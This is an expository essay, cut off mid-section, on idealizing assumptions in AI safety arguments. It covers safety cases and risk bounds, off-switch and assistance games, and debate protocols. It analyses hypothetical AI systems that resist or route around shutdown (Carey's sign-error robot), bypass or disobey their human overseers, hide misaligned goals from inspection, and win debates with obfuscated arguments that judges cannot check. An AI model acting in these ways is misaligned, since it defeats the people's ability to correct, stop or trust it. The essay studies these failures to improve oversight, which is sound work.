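# Idealized assumptions in AI safety proposals, and how safety cases can state and test them

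## What an idealizing assumption is, and why one can hide a failure

AI safety is research on how to build, train and supervise AI systems so that they do not cause serious harm. Most arguments that a proposed method works have the form "if conditions A hold, the system is safe." A might be that training went as intended, or that the people who check the system's answers can tell good ones from bad ones. This form of argument is reasonable. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) starts from the premise that no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a claim of dependability is useful only if it is explicit.

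An idealizing assumption is a condition that a safety argument needs but that a real system meets only roughly or not at all. Someone who reads only the argument's conclusion may not know about this mismatch, even if the person who made the argument does.

### Four idealizations

Perfect optimization is the assumption that training or reasoning finds the best strategy for the stated objective. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a method in which developers repeatedly train a model to imitate a human who has the model's help. According to a footnote in the paper, reaching the method's ideal end point would require infinite training data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

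Faithful implementation is the assumption that the system as built and trained matches the analysed design. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of control software used imperial units and the software connected to it expected metric ones. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses this example in its study of how risk calculations go wrong.

An incorruptible overseer is a human or machine judge who sees what matters, judges it correctly and is never deceived. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train a model on people's ratings of its answers, relies on something close to this. One of its strong assumptions, according to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025), is that the raters recognize good performance.

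The last of the four is an accurate world model. A world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A proof that a program will keep a reactor cool is of little use if the equations for the reactor are wrong. Ord and colleagues give an example from outside AI, the American nuclear test Castle Bravo of 1954. The designers understood the physics, but their model left out what lithium-7 would contribute, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

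These categories overlap. In RLHF, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the human ratings and then replaces the raters. If it predicts them badly, one could call that a fault in the overseer or in the implementation, and the choice matters little.

### Why theorists idealize

Nobody can yet prove much about large neural networks. According to Dung and Mai, this is because such networks are highly non-linear statistical models of often chaotic processes, such as human behaviour. Theorists who want to prove something therefore replace the network with something simpler, such as a player who always finds the best move.

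Other sciences also use idealizations, often without problems. Newtonian mechanics is not correct, but it is good enough for most engineering, though useless for electron orbitals. For this reason Ord and colleagues ask whether a model is adequate rather than true, meaning that it predicts the relevant features at the required precision. An idealization is a mistake only when the gap between the ideal and the real system is large enough to matter for the purpose at hand.

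Idealizing also lets a researcher work on one part of a problem at a time. Hubinger separates outer alignment (whether we would like a model that really was trying to achieve the objective we train for) from inner alignment (whether training produces such a model). By assuming perfect optimization, a researcher can work on outer alignment alone. If the ideal version of a method behaves badly, its inventor can find that out before anyone builds anything.

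A theorem proved under idealized conditions has two uses. It can show that a method could work in principle. It can also help support a claim that a real system is safe, but this requires separate evidence that the system meets those conditions, or comes close enough, because the theorem doesn't show that.

It is easy to slide from the modest use to the ambitious one. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Dung and Mai report that under idealized assumptions, some debate protocols have equilibria that favour the truth. An equilibrium is a state of a game in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. They later use a table to compare seven alignment methods against seven ways such methods can fail. One of these is deceptive alignment, where a system only pretends to share its developers' goals. Based on the formal results, they give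 debate a tick for deceptive alignment, meaning that it does not have this problem. Their text appropriately hedges this with "if successful" and a remark that whether debate works in practice is an open question, but the table shows only the tick.

### Safety cases and defeaters

For decades, industries such as nuclear power and aviation have had to turn "safe if A" into a decision about a particular machine, and one of their tools is the safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The developer usually writes the case, and someone else reviews it. It then goes to a decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator, who treats the system as unsafe until convinced by the argument.

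A safety case starts from a top claim, which should be about an outcome. In one sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer must show that the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. The argument splits the top claim into smaller and smaller claims until each rests on evidence, such as test results or an outside team's report. The case must also state its scope, including the assumptions under which it holds. The sketch allows for one year of expected improvement from better prompting and surrounding software. If the model improves by more than that, the developer must write a new case.

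Engineers have notations for recording such conditions. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) record them in a "sideclaim" attached to a step of the argument and remark that these conditions are often the main source of remaining doubt.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of inference. In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein illustrate this with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. Tweety might be a penguin, which would make the claim false. Tweety might be a bat, which would make the evidence wrong. Or Tweety might be a chick of a species that flies, in which case the evidence is right but the conclusion does not follow from it.

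When an idealizing assumption is false, the evidence that relies on it is often accurate but does not support the conclusion. Suppose a developer reports that human raters approved 99% of a model's answers. If the raters could not spot the bad answers, the figure can be accurate and still give no reason to think the answers were good. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

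### What a doubtful assumption does to a risk estimate

Suppose a careful report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is the chance of catastrophe given that the report's argument is sound. The chance that the argument is unsound is not in the number, and cannot be, since no argument can fully allow for its own failure. Write A for "the assumptions hold". By the ordinary rules of probability,

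P(harm) = P(harm given A) · P(A) + P(harm given not A) · P(not A).

A safety argument supplies P(harm given A). Usually nobody knows P(harm given not A), but no probability is greater than 1, and putting 1 in its place gives an upper bound:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm given A) · P(A) + P(not A).

Suppose the risk is 1 in 10,000 if the assumptions hold, and we are 95% confident that they do. Then the bound on the overall risk is 0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.05, or about 5%. Nearly all of it comes from the doubt about the assumptions. If the developer works for another year and reduces the risk under the assumptions to one in a billion, the bound is still about 5%. An idealizing assumption can hide a failure in this way because the headline figure keeps improving while the doubt that dominates the bound stays the same.

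Safety engineers derived the same formula separately. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, consider an expert who believes with probability 1 − x that a system fails on fewer than a fraction y of the occasions when someone needs it. In the worst case, the system is certain to fail if the expert is wrong, and the chance of failure is then at most x + y − xy. To support a requirement of 1 failure in 1,000 with an argument that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the expert needs to be 99.91% sure of the argument. For a requirement of 1 in 100,000, the expert needs to be more than 99.999% sure. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would express such confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

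Most arguments need several assumptions to hold at once, which makes failure more likely. If five independent assumptions are each 95% likely to be true, the probability that all five are true is 0.95^5, or about 77%, leaving a 23% chance that at least one is false. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) does the reverse calculation for a small fragment of a safety case about AI-assisted hacking. The fragment has seven components, and to be 95% sure of the whole fragment, one must be about 99.3% sure of each component.

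The assumption of independence is itself an idealization here. The fragment's main claim is that the developer would notice a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Staff would have to detect the attack within one day, update the safety case within another five, and switch the model off within one more. Barrett and colleagues observe that all three steps may depend on the same budget, people and research. If they do, a year of cuts would weaken all three at once.

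How much dependence between assumptions matters depends on how the argument combines them. It matters less than one might expect when every assumption has to hold. If the five assumptions, each 95% likely to hold, are independent, the probability that all of them hold is 77%. The Fréchet bound, a standard result that Bloomfield and Rushby use, shows that this probability is at least 75% however the assumptions depend on one another. If they all hold or all fail together, it is 95%, so shared causes can even help.

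Assuming that backup safeguards fail independently can make disaster look much less likely than it is. Dung and Mai imagine ten safeguards, each enough to prevent disaster and each with a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but one in ten if they always fail together. Dung and Mai suspect that today's safety methods are closer to the second case. In what they call an exploratory analysis, they find that RLHF and two closely related methods share almost all their failure modes, because all three build on the same training process and assume that judging a piece of work is easier than doing it.

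### An upper bound is not an estimate

A 5% chance that a system's assumptions are wrong does not imply a 5% chance of disaster, because the bound treats every failed assumption as certain harm, and most are far from certain to cause it. For the report with the one-in-a-billion figure, Ord and colleagues suppose a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The total risk is then just over one in a million, which is about a thousand times the report's figure and a thousandth of what the bound would give.

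The chance of a flaw in that example is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of retractions in biomedical journals, in which between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny that the top ones get. The chance of catastrophe given a flaw is much harder to defend. Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what value to give this chance for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva.

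The safety report for an older accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States, argued that its collisions were safe because cosmic rays cause similar ones all the time and the Earth is still here. But if such collisions did destroy planets, only people on lucky planets would be around to make the argument, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than the report assumed. The collider ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom reread the argument and noticed this gap. They repaired the argument and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion held even though the assumption was false.

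Multiplying confidences or adding up doubts also makes a long, thorough safety case look worse than a short, careless one, because each extra claim adds some doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby, who used to propose both methods, no longer recommend them for general use. The bound is more useful for choosing which assumption to work on next than for estimating how dangerous a system is.

### Failing safe and failing dangerously

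The consequences of a false assumption matter as much as the likelihood that it is false. Safety engineers already make this distinction for equipment. The international standard IEC 61508, which Bloomfield and colleagues use as their example, sets targets for safety functions in terms of dangerous failures rather than all failures.

One can sort assumptions the same way. An assumption is fail-safe if, when it is false, the method stops or gives no answer instead of a wrong one. Suppose a company runs an AI-written program only after an automatic checker has found a proof that the program is harmless. The company assumes that the checker will find a proof within an hour. This assumption is fail-safe, because if it is false, the program does not run. The company also assumes that the checker's rules of logic are sound. If they are not, the checker may approve a harmful program, and the approval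 will look like any other.

The bound changes accordingly. If stopping does no harm, only the dangerous failures count:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm given A) · P(A) + P(A fails dangerously).

In the example with 95% confidence, suppose four of the five percentage points of doubt concern failures that only stop the system. The bound then drops from about 5% to about 1%, even though confidence in A is still 95%.

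Stopping is not always a safe way to fail, for example when a flight controller gives no answer in mid-air. Stopping also costs money. Dung and Mai call such costs a safety tax, and argue that a higher tax creates a stronger incentive to skip the safety measure. People may therefore soon switch off a checker that blocks half of their programs.

Assuming that an overseer cannot be corrupted is dangerous because an overseer who has been tricked keeps approving, which hides the failure. When the assumption of perfect optimization fails, the failure can be visible or hidden. Imperfect training may produce a system that is plainly bad at its job, in which case the developer notices and tries again. It may also produce a capable system that pursues a different goal, one that happened to score well in training. Hubinger worries most about a model that hides this difference, because it would actively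 try to trick anyone inspecting it after training. Hubinger thinks the checks probably have to be part of training, so that they prevent the deception rather than having to catch it afterwards.

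## The off-switch game: a rational human and a correct prior

If an AI system turns out to pursue the wrong goal, its developers can try to switch it off. A capable system may have a reason to prevent this, because almost any goal is harder to reach once the system is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down.

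One proposal is to build the system so that it is unsure what people want. A human who reaches for the off switch then gives it useful information, so it has a reason to allow the shutdown. In 2016, Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley proved that this works in a simple game between a human and a robot. Their proof assumes that the human judges correctly and that the robot's beliefs about the human do not rule out the truth.

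### Assistance games

The off-switch game belongs to a family that researchers now usually call assistance games. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined this family. In these games, a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a prior, a probability for each possible value of θ, and revises it as it watches what the human does.

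In one example, θ is the value of a paperclip to the human and 1 − θ is the value of a staple. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so the human slightly prefers paperclips. A human acting alone would make two paperclips, and a robot that inferred a preference for paperclips would then make 90 more, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, which is worth 0.04 less than two paperclips, a robot that interprets the hint correctly makes 50 of each, worth 50. Playing well therefore includes teaching the robot, and it requires both players to interpret hints the same way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a real implementation would have to deal with failures of coordination.

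### The robot's three options

The off-switch game is an assistance game with a single round. In the version by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, the robot is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can

- act at once, bypassing the human, which is worth U;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
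- defer: propose the action and let the human either allow it (worth U) or switch the robot off (worth 0).

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Deferring is then worth max(U, 0), which is at least U and at least 0. Whatever the robot believes about U, it therefore expects to do at least as well by deferring as by acting or switching itself off. If it gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U, deferring is strictly better. The same argument proves the theorem that free information never has negative expected value.

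*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells Russell's example of a robot assistant that can book Alice an expensive hotel. The robot believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything between −40 and 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

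### How often may the human be wrong?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that people are not always rational. They give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

A simpler case than theirs shows how much error the argument can stand. Let the action be worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, with p above one half. Acting at once is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1). Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever way the action would turn out. Good actions then go ahead with probability 1 − e and bad ones with probability e, so deferring is worth

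10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e).

This is a special case of a formula that *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) derives for any belief and any pattern of human error. Deferring beats acting only if e, the probability that the human is wrong, is below 1 − p, the probability the robot assigns to being wrong itself.

| Robot's confidence p | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect human | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
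|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.999 | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.1% |

A robot that is 60% sure its action is good will defer even to a very unreliable supervisor. At 99.9%, a human who slips once in 500 decisions is too unreliable. The gain from asking also shrinks to 0.01, so the robot has no incentive to ask if the downside of asking is larger than that, even if the human is perfect. Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022) makes the general point that asking takes people's time and attention, and that a robot which weighs this will sometimes act without asking.

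A constant error rate is a harsh assumption. In the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, people err mostly when little is at stake, which makes deferring more attractive. With a bell-curve belief about U, with mean μ and variance σ², they find that the advantage of deferring is

σ² × (average rate at which approval rises with U) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess).

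Uncertainty and human good sense strengthen the incentive, and a confident estimate far from zero weakens it, as in the simpler case.

The robot might also mishear Alice's yes as no, or her no as yes, a case Neth considers. In a second version of the hotel example, the value of booking is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 with perfect hearing. If the robot mishears with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so a mishearing rate of about 1.2% is enough to make it book without asking. In the first version, where the robot was much less sure, the limit is about 31%.

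If the robot's confidence is justified, bypassing the human doesn't hurt the human. With p at 0.999 and a human who errs 1% of the time, acting is worth 9.98 and deferring 9.89. But a robot with unjustified confidence behaves the same way. If the true p is 0.6, bypassing the human yields 2 on average, compared with 5.9 for deferring, and the robot has no reason to reconsider.

Designers can't avoid the need for a correct prior by making the robot uncertain about everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot less certain than its evidence warrants defers more but is less useful, and that the loss in usefulness grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

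### Obedience as a trade-off

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a longer interaction in which the human gives an order at each step and the robot decides whether to follow it. The robot learns the human's preferences from the orders. If the human is perfectly rational, the best robot always obeys. If not, a robot with a correct model does better by sometimes disobeying than by always obeying, and this advantage is eventually larger when the human's orders are worse.

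They then gave the robot a wrong model of the human's preferences. In their simulations the robot chose among ten actions, and the human's preferences depended on ten features of each action. A robot whose model had too few features disobeyed more than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. A robot whose model had irrelevant extra features was more obedient than necessary, but still did better than a blindly obedient one. This suggests that it is better to give the robot a model with too many features than one with too few.

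Milli and colleagues also proposed a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its model, when fitted to each order alone, would recommend the same action. If the model often fails this check, the robot concludes that features are missing and keeps obeying. In the simulations, the test helped when features were missing and did no harm when none were. The robot is stress-testing an assumption of its own model, and like any such test, this one detects only certain faults.

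### Carey's sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what happens if the programmers make a mistake. One of the scenarios runs as follows.

1. The robot can take a risky action worth 2 − 52θ to the human or a safe one worth 1. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50.
2. With probability 10%, a programmer has typed a plus for the minus, and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ. It has the right prior over θ. It does not consider that the formula might be wrong.
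3. The faulty robot values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it starts on the risky action whatever the human advises.
4. The human can now order a shutdown, worth 0. The robot still expects at least 2 from continuing. It knows that the human errs occasionally (less than 1% of the time), and under its formula no sensible person would give this order, so it treats the order as a slip and carries on.
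5. The bug and θ = 1 coincide in 5% of cases. Each costs 50, which takes 2.5 off the average. No other case is worth more than 2, so the human loses on average however well they play.

In the worked example's terms, the faulty robot has p = 1, so the threshold 1 − p is zero and any human error is enough to end deference. The human here does everything right. The robot learns about θ from the human, but nothing the human does can show it that the formula is wrong.

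The theorem does not cover this case because it calculates the gain from deferring using the robot's own beliefs, which are wrong here. Carey used a sign error for simplicity and argues that a wrong prior would do the same damage. Such mistakes are likely in practice because exact reasoning over every possible world and set of human values is intractable, so programmers will have to use approximations.

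In the scenario above, the programmers could solve the problem by hard-coding obedience to the shutdown order. The human recommends the safe action, then orders a shutdown if the robot ignores the advice. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot can reach its goal by a route on which nobody can press the button, the faulty robot takes that route, and the expected loss is again 2.5.

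Carey tried two repairs. The first gives the robot a large reward for shutting down, which makes the faulty robot shut down but also the working one, so the human gains nothing. The second gives the robot, when it shuts down, the reward it would have expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the button would slightly reduce the robot's reward, but if avoiding it brings a small benefit, perhaps because the button's parts are useful for something else, the robot avoids it.

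The test by Milli and colleagues fails here as well. Suppose a bug makes the robot treat two actions, one good and one bad, as the same action. It sees the human choose this action every time, so it predicts the choice perfectly and passes the test. Once the robot is free to choose, it always performs the bad one, so if the good action was shutting down, it will never shut down.

### Resting shutdown on one small module

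An off switch is for emergencies in which other safeguards have failed. Carey concludes that it should not depend on a flawless prior, a flawless reward formula and a flawless list of actions, and proposes a small, simple module that watches for shutdown commands and whose code people could rigorously verify. The rest of the system would have to meet three conditions, even if it contained serious errors:

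- the module can override its actions;
- it has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module;
- it has some small incentive to keep the module.

This would greatly reduce the amount of code that has to be right. But a proof about the module would cover only the module, under stated conditions, and the second requirement concerns everything outside it. Carey's own repairs failed to meet that requirement. Carey thinks systems meeting all three requirements could be described within the assistance-game framework, but does not describe one.

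### When the human and the robot see different things

In the original game, the human has all the relevant information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps the human perfectly rational.

In the main example, an assistant has some code that would delete files on a user's computer. The user knows whether the operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

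| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best by refusing on version 1.0 and approving on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does better by running old-style code without asking and asking only about new-style code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. So the best policy bypasses a perfectly rational user half of the time, even though both players have the same interests.

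Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the user knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the user knows. Between these extremes, giving the user more information can reduce deference. In a variant with three operating-system versions, the assistant always asks a user who sees only the first digit of the version number. When the user sees the full number, the assistant's best policy is to ask about only one of the two types of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send a message first can also reduce deference. In some games, adding one possible message changes the assistant's behavior from always asking to almost never asking.

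These examples show that giving the overseer more information, a common fix, has no guaranteed effect on deference. They don't show that the lost deference is harmful, because by construction the policy that asks less serves the user best, as long as the payoffs describe what the user wants. Garber and colleagues worry about cases in which the payoffs leave something out, and they do not know how often games like theirs arise in practice.

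*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) starts from an adapted version of this game. It gives the agent a small set of separate utilities that are sufficient for corrigibility in the game, rather than relying on uncertainty to produce deference. It also defines a working switch as one where the agent must end up off if it waits and the human answers "off". The proposal still depends on someone building an agent that has the specified utilities.

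### The defenders' replies

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stated most of their assumptions, and in their conclusion they list repeated play and wrong models as future work. In a comment on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Gleave writes that, as far as Gleave knows, the inventors of assistance games never claimed to have solved the problem under Carey's conditions, and that any method can fail if its builders implement it wrongly. This is fair to the inventors, but it leaves open what a developer should do about bugs.

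Gleave also questions whether perfect corrigibility is desirable. A household robot that asks for permission before it picks up each mug would be safe but nearly useless. It may be enough for a robot to ask when it is unsure, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated.

Some failures of deference are mild. Freedman and Gleave extend the game to 100 rounds with two possible actions. The robot proposes the first action, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot learns that the first action is bad, but the second might still be good, so it stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round and proposes the second action in the next. It has disobeyed, but it has not done what the human rejected. Adding a third answer, "wait", fixes this, because a human who still says "shut down" has then rejected the second action too. The assumption is close to fail-safe, because the robot mostly pauses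 when it is false. Carey's sign error is dangerous because the robot goes ahead with the action that the human tried to stop.

The longest-running dispute is about what the robot does after it has finished learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their result depends on the human's decision being the robot's only source of information about U. With another source, the robot might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues more generally that a robot uncertain about its goal does better to learn the goal by observing people than to let them shut it down, and that it has no more reason to defer once it has learned all it can.

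Russell answered a version of the objection in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), which discusses a robot that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. He replied that the robot's prior must have given every other human goal a probability of zero, and that nobody should build such a robot. With a broad prior, the robot stays cautious and keeps asking. Even if the prior excludes the exact truth but includes something 0.1% different, people would probably still be far better off with the robot than without it.

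Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute raised the objection, replied that a robot stops asking when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also expects any learning rule that people can now write down to settle far from what they value. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives a precise case in which the robot cannot get enough evidence. Suppose that every action that is best under the human's true goal is also best under some rival goal. If the robot assumes that the human acts as though alone, even a perfectly rational choice cannot make it certain of the true goal. Under that assumption, if the two goals recommend exactly the same actions, the robot learns nothing. The paper's remedy, as in the paperclip example, is for the human to choose actions in order to teach and for the robot to expect this.

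Both sides agree that what matters is whether the robot can end up with a wrong model of human wishes that no later evidence would correct. Russell is right that a good prior would prevent this. Carey's scenario shows that a single mistyped character can still cause it, even when the designers meant to leave room for doubt. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still lists the same conditions for deference: calibrated uncertainty, a sufficiently rational human and no other source of the same information.

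Neth adds that the theorem about free information assumes the agent, here the robot, is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. This is an assumption of perfect optimization. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and an agent that gives any probability to its own mistakes will, in some situations, do better to refuse free information.

Methods for solving assistance games have also become more practical. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) reduced the computation needed by an exponential factor and removed the assumption that the human is rational. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, the first scalable solver, which gave effective help in the video game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. That is a very broad prior, and it answers the complaint that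 assistance games work only in toy problems. But experimenters can make sure that a video game player's true goal is among the candidates, while for human values in general they have no such list to check against.

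## Debate between AI systems: players who always find the best move

In the off-switch game, the human can tell whether the robot's proposal is good. That is less plausible when the proposal is a long legal contract or a large change to a program. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising work that people cannot fully check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue about such work in front of a human judge and rewarding the winner. The paper supported the idea with a theorem about players who always find the best move. Real systems do not always find it, and much of the later theory tries to prove similar results for players with limited computing power.

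### One path through the tree of arguments

In a debate, each system answers the same question, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. The developers train both systems on the verdicts. If training makes honesty the best strategy, people can later ask one of the systems a question and use its answer without holding a debate.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins, even though neither has compared the beaches or the weather. A full justification would be a tree of every point and every reply, including replies to replies, and the debate follows only one path through it.

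A single debate can stand in for the whole tree of possible arguments only if both players are strong. A beginner who watches two professionals play Go can count the score at the end, and the result is evidence about moves the beginner could not have judged. But if Bob had not known about expedited passports, the judge would have chosen Alaska for a bad reason. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test.

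### What the theorem lets the debaters do

To prove a theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. This program can handle problems in the class NP if it is given a proposed solution to check. If it instead watches a debate with polynomially many turns and optimal play, it can handle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

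One of their examples is counting primes. There are six primes up to 16, but suppose Alice says there are seven.

1. Alice has to say where they are. She claims four between 1 and 8 and three between 9 and 16.
2. Bob knows that the second half contains only 11 and 13, so he challenges it. Alice claims two between 9 and 12 and one between 13 and 16.
3. Bob challenges 9 to 12. Alice claims one prime in 9 and 10 and another in 11 and 12.
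4. Bob challenges the first pair. Alice claims that 9 is prime and 10 is not.
5. Bob challenges 9. The judge checks it and finds that 9 = 3 × 3.

The judge has added a few small numbers and tested one. For primes up to 2^200, the debate needs only 200 such halvings. But Bob has to know the right count for each half, and the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite would take about 2^100 steps, or roughly 10^30. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computation, so they can search the entire tree of arguments, whatever its size, before saying anything.

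Irving and colleagues described the complexity results as analogies and did not expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They tested debate on a far smaller task, in which two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw nothing else. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests in which people debated and judged physics questions. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and exploited ambiguous words, so the researchers changed the rules to stop them. To deal with ambiguity, they added cross-examination. With AI debaters, the organizers save a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later question that copy, which does not know how the debate continued. In theory, cross-examination extends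 the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long, but this result also assumes unbounded debaters.

One tactic survived all the changes. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that there is a flaw somewhere, and neither can locate it.

For example, let x be the product of two different secret primes of about 300 digits each. Both debaters know from a fast test that x is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them on an ordinary computer. Alice still claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to √x into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that exactly one of these ten claims is false, but he can only guess which, with a one in ten chance of being right. Alice then divides the range he chose into ten smaller ranges, and the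 process repeats. After about 300 rounds, a single number is left for the judge to check. Bob wins only if he guessed right every time, which has a probability of about 10^−300.

Alice does not know where the factor is either, and she needed almost no computation to set Bob an impossible task. Assuming unbounded debaters had obscured this problem, because an unbounded Bob would factor x.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate, since judges could learn to distrust arguments of this form. They were more worried about the physics arguments, because they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying and saw no way to distinguish these from honest ones. To build an obfuscated argument, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater then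 claims that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and repeats the procedure for each of these two claims.

Honest arguments can look much like obfuscated ones. Barnes and Christiano drew up two honest arguments, each of which had about 30 steps with less than half of it written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single step. So a judge who trusts long arguments in which nobody can point to a flaw will accept some obfuscated ones, but distrusting such arguments would mean rejecting many honest ones. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, we can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which are roughly those whose supporting argument is short enough for a debater to write out in full.

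### Doubly-efficient debate: writing the whole argument down

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, accepted that limit and studied what debate can do within it. Suppose that solving a problem takes T steps, some of which require human judgement. Alice writes out all T steps, Bob names one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. An honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, little more than it takes to solve the problem. The number of human judgements does not grow with T. Both results hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

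This prevents the trick with the ranges, because Alice cannot write out the check of about 10^300 candidates that she would need to claim that x has no factors.

Human judgement is noisy, so a second protocol asks Alice to predict it. In a review of studies on caffeine and learning, she might exclude one study as clearly flawed and predict that three quarters of human raters would agree. If Bob objects, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters. This protocol requires that the final answer not be too sensitive to small shifts in opinion. If shifting the probability of every judgement by at most δ can shift the probability of the final answer by at most Kδ, the number of human judgements needed grows with K². Even when K is 1, settling one objection takes about 20 million samples of human judgement with the constants printed in the protocol,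 although a computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

The honest side now has to produce an argument that a very patient human could check from beginning to end, rather than search an exponential tree. A model may have no such argument of manageable length, for instance if it learned a shortcut from a huge number of examples. The theorem also assumes that the debaters predict human judgement very accurately, and that this judgement is correct apart from the noise. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list all of these as open problems. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols that need only one debater for the same kind of computation.

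### Prover-estimator debate: saying how likely a flaw is

For software, a complete written argument would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, considered this too great a sacrifice. They went back to splitting claims into subclaims, but Bob now estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of having to find the flaw.

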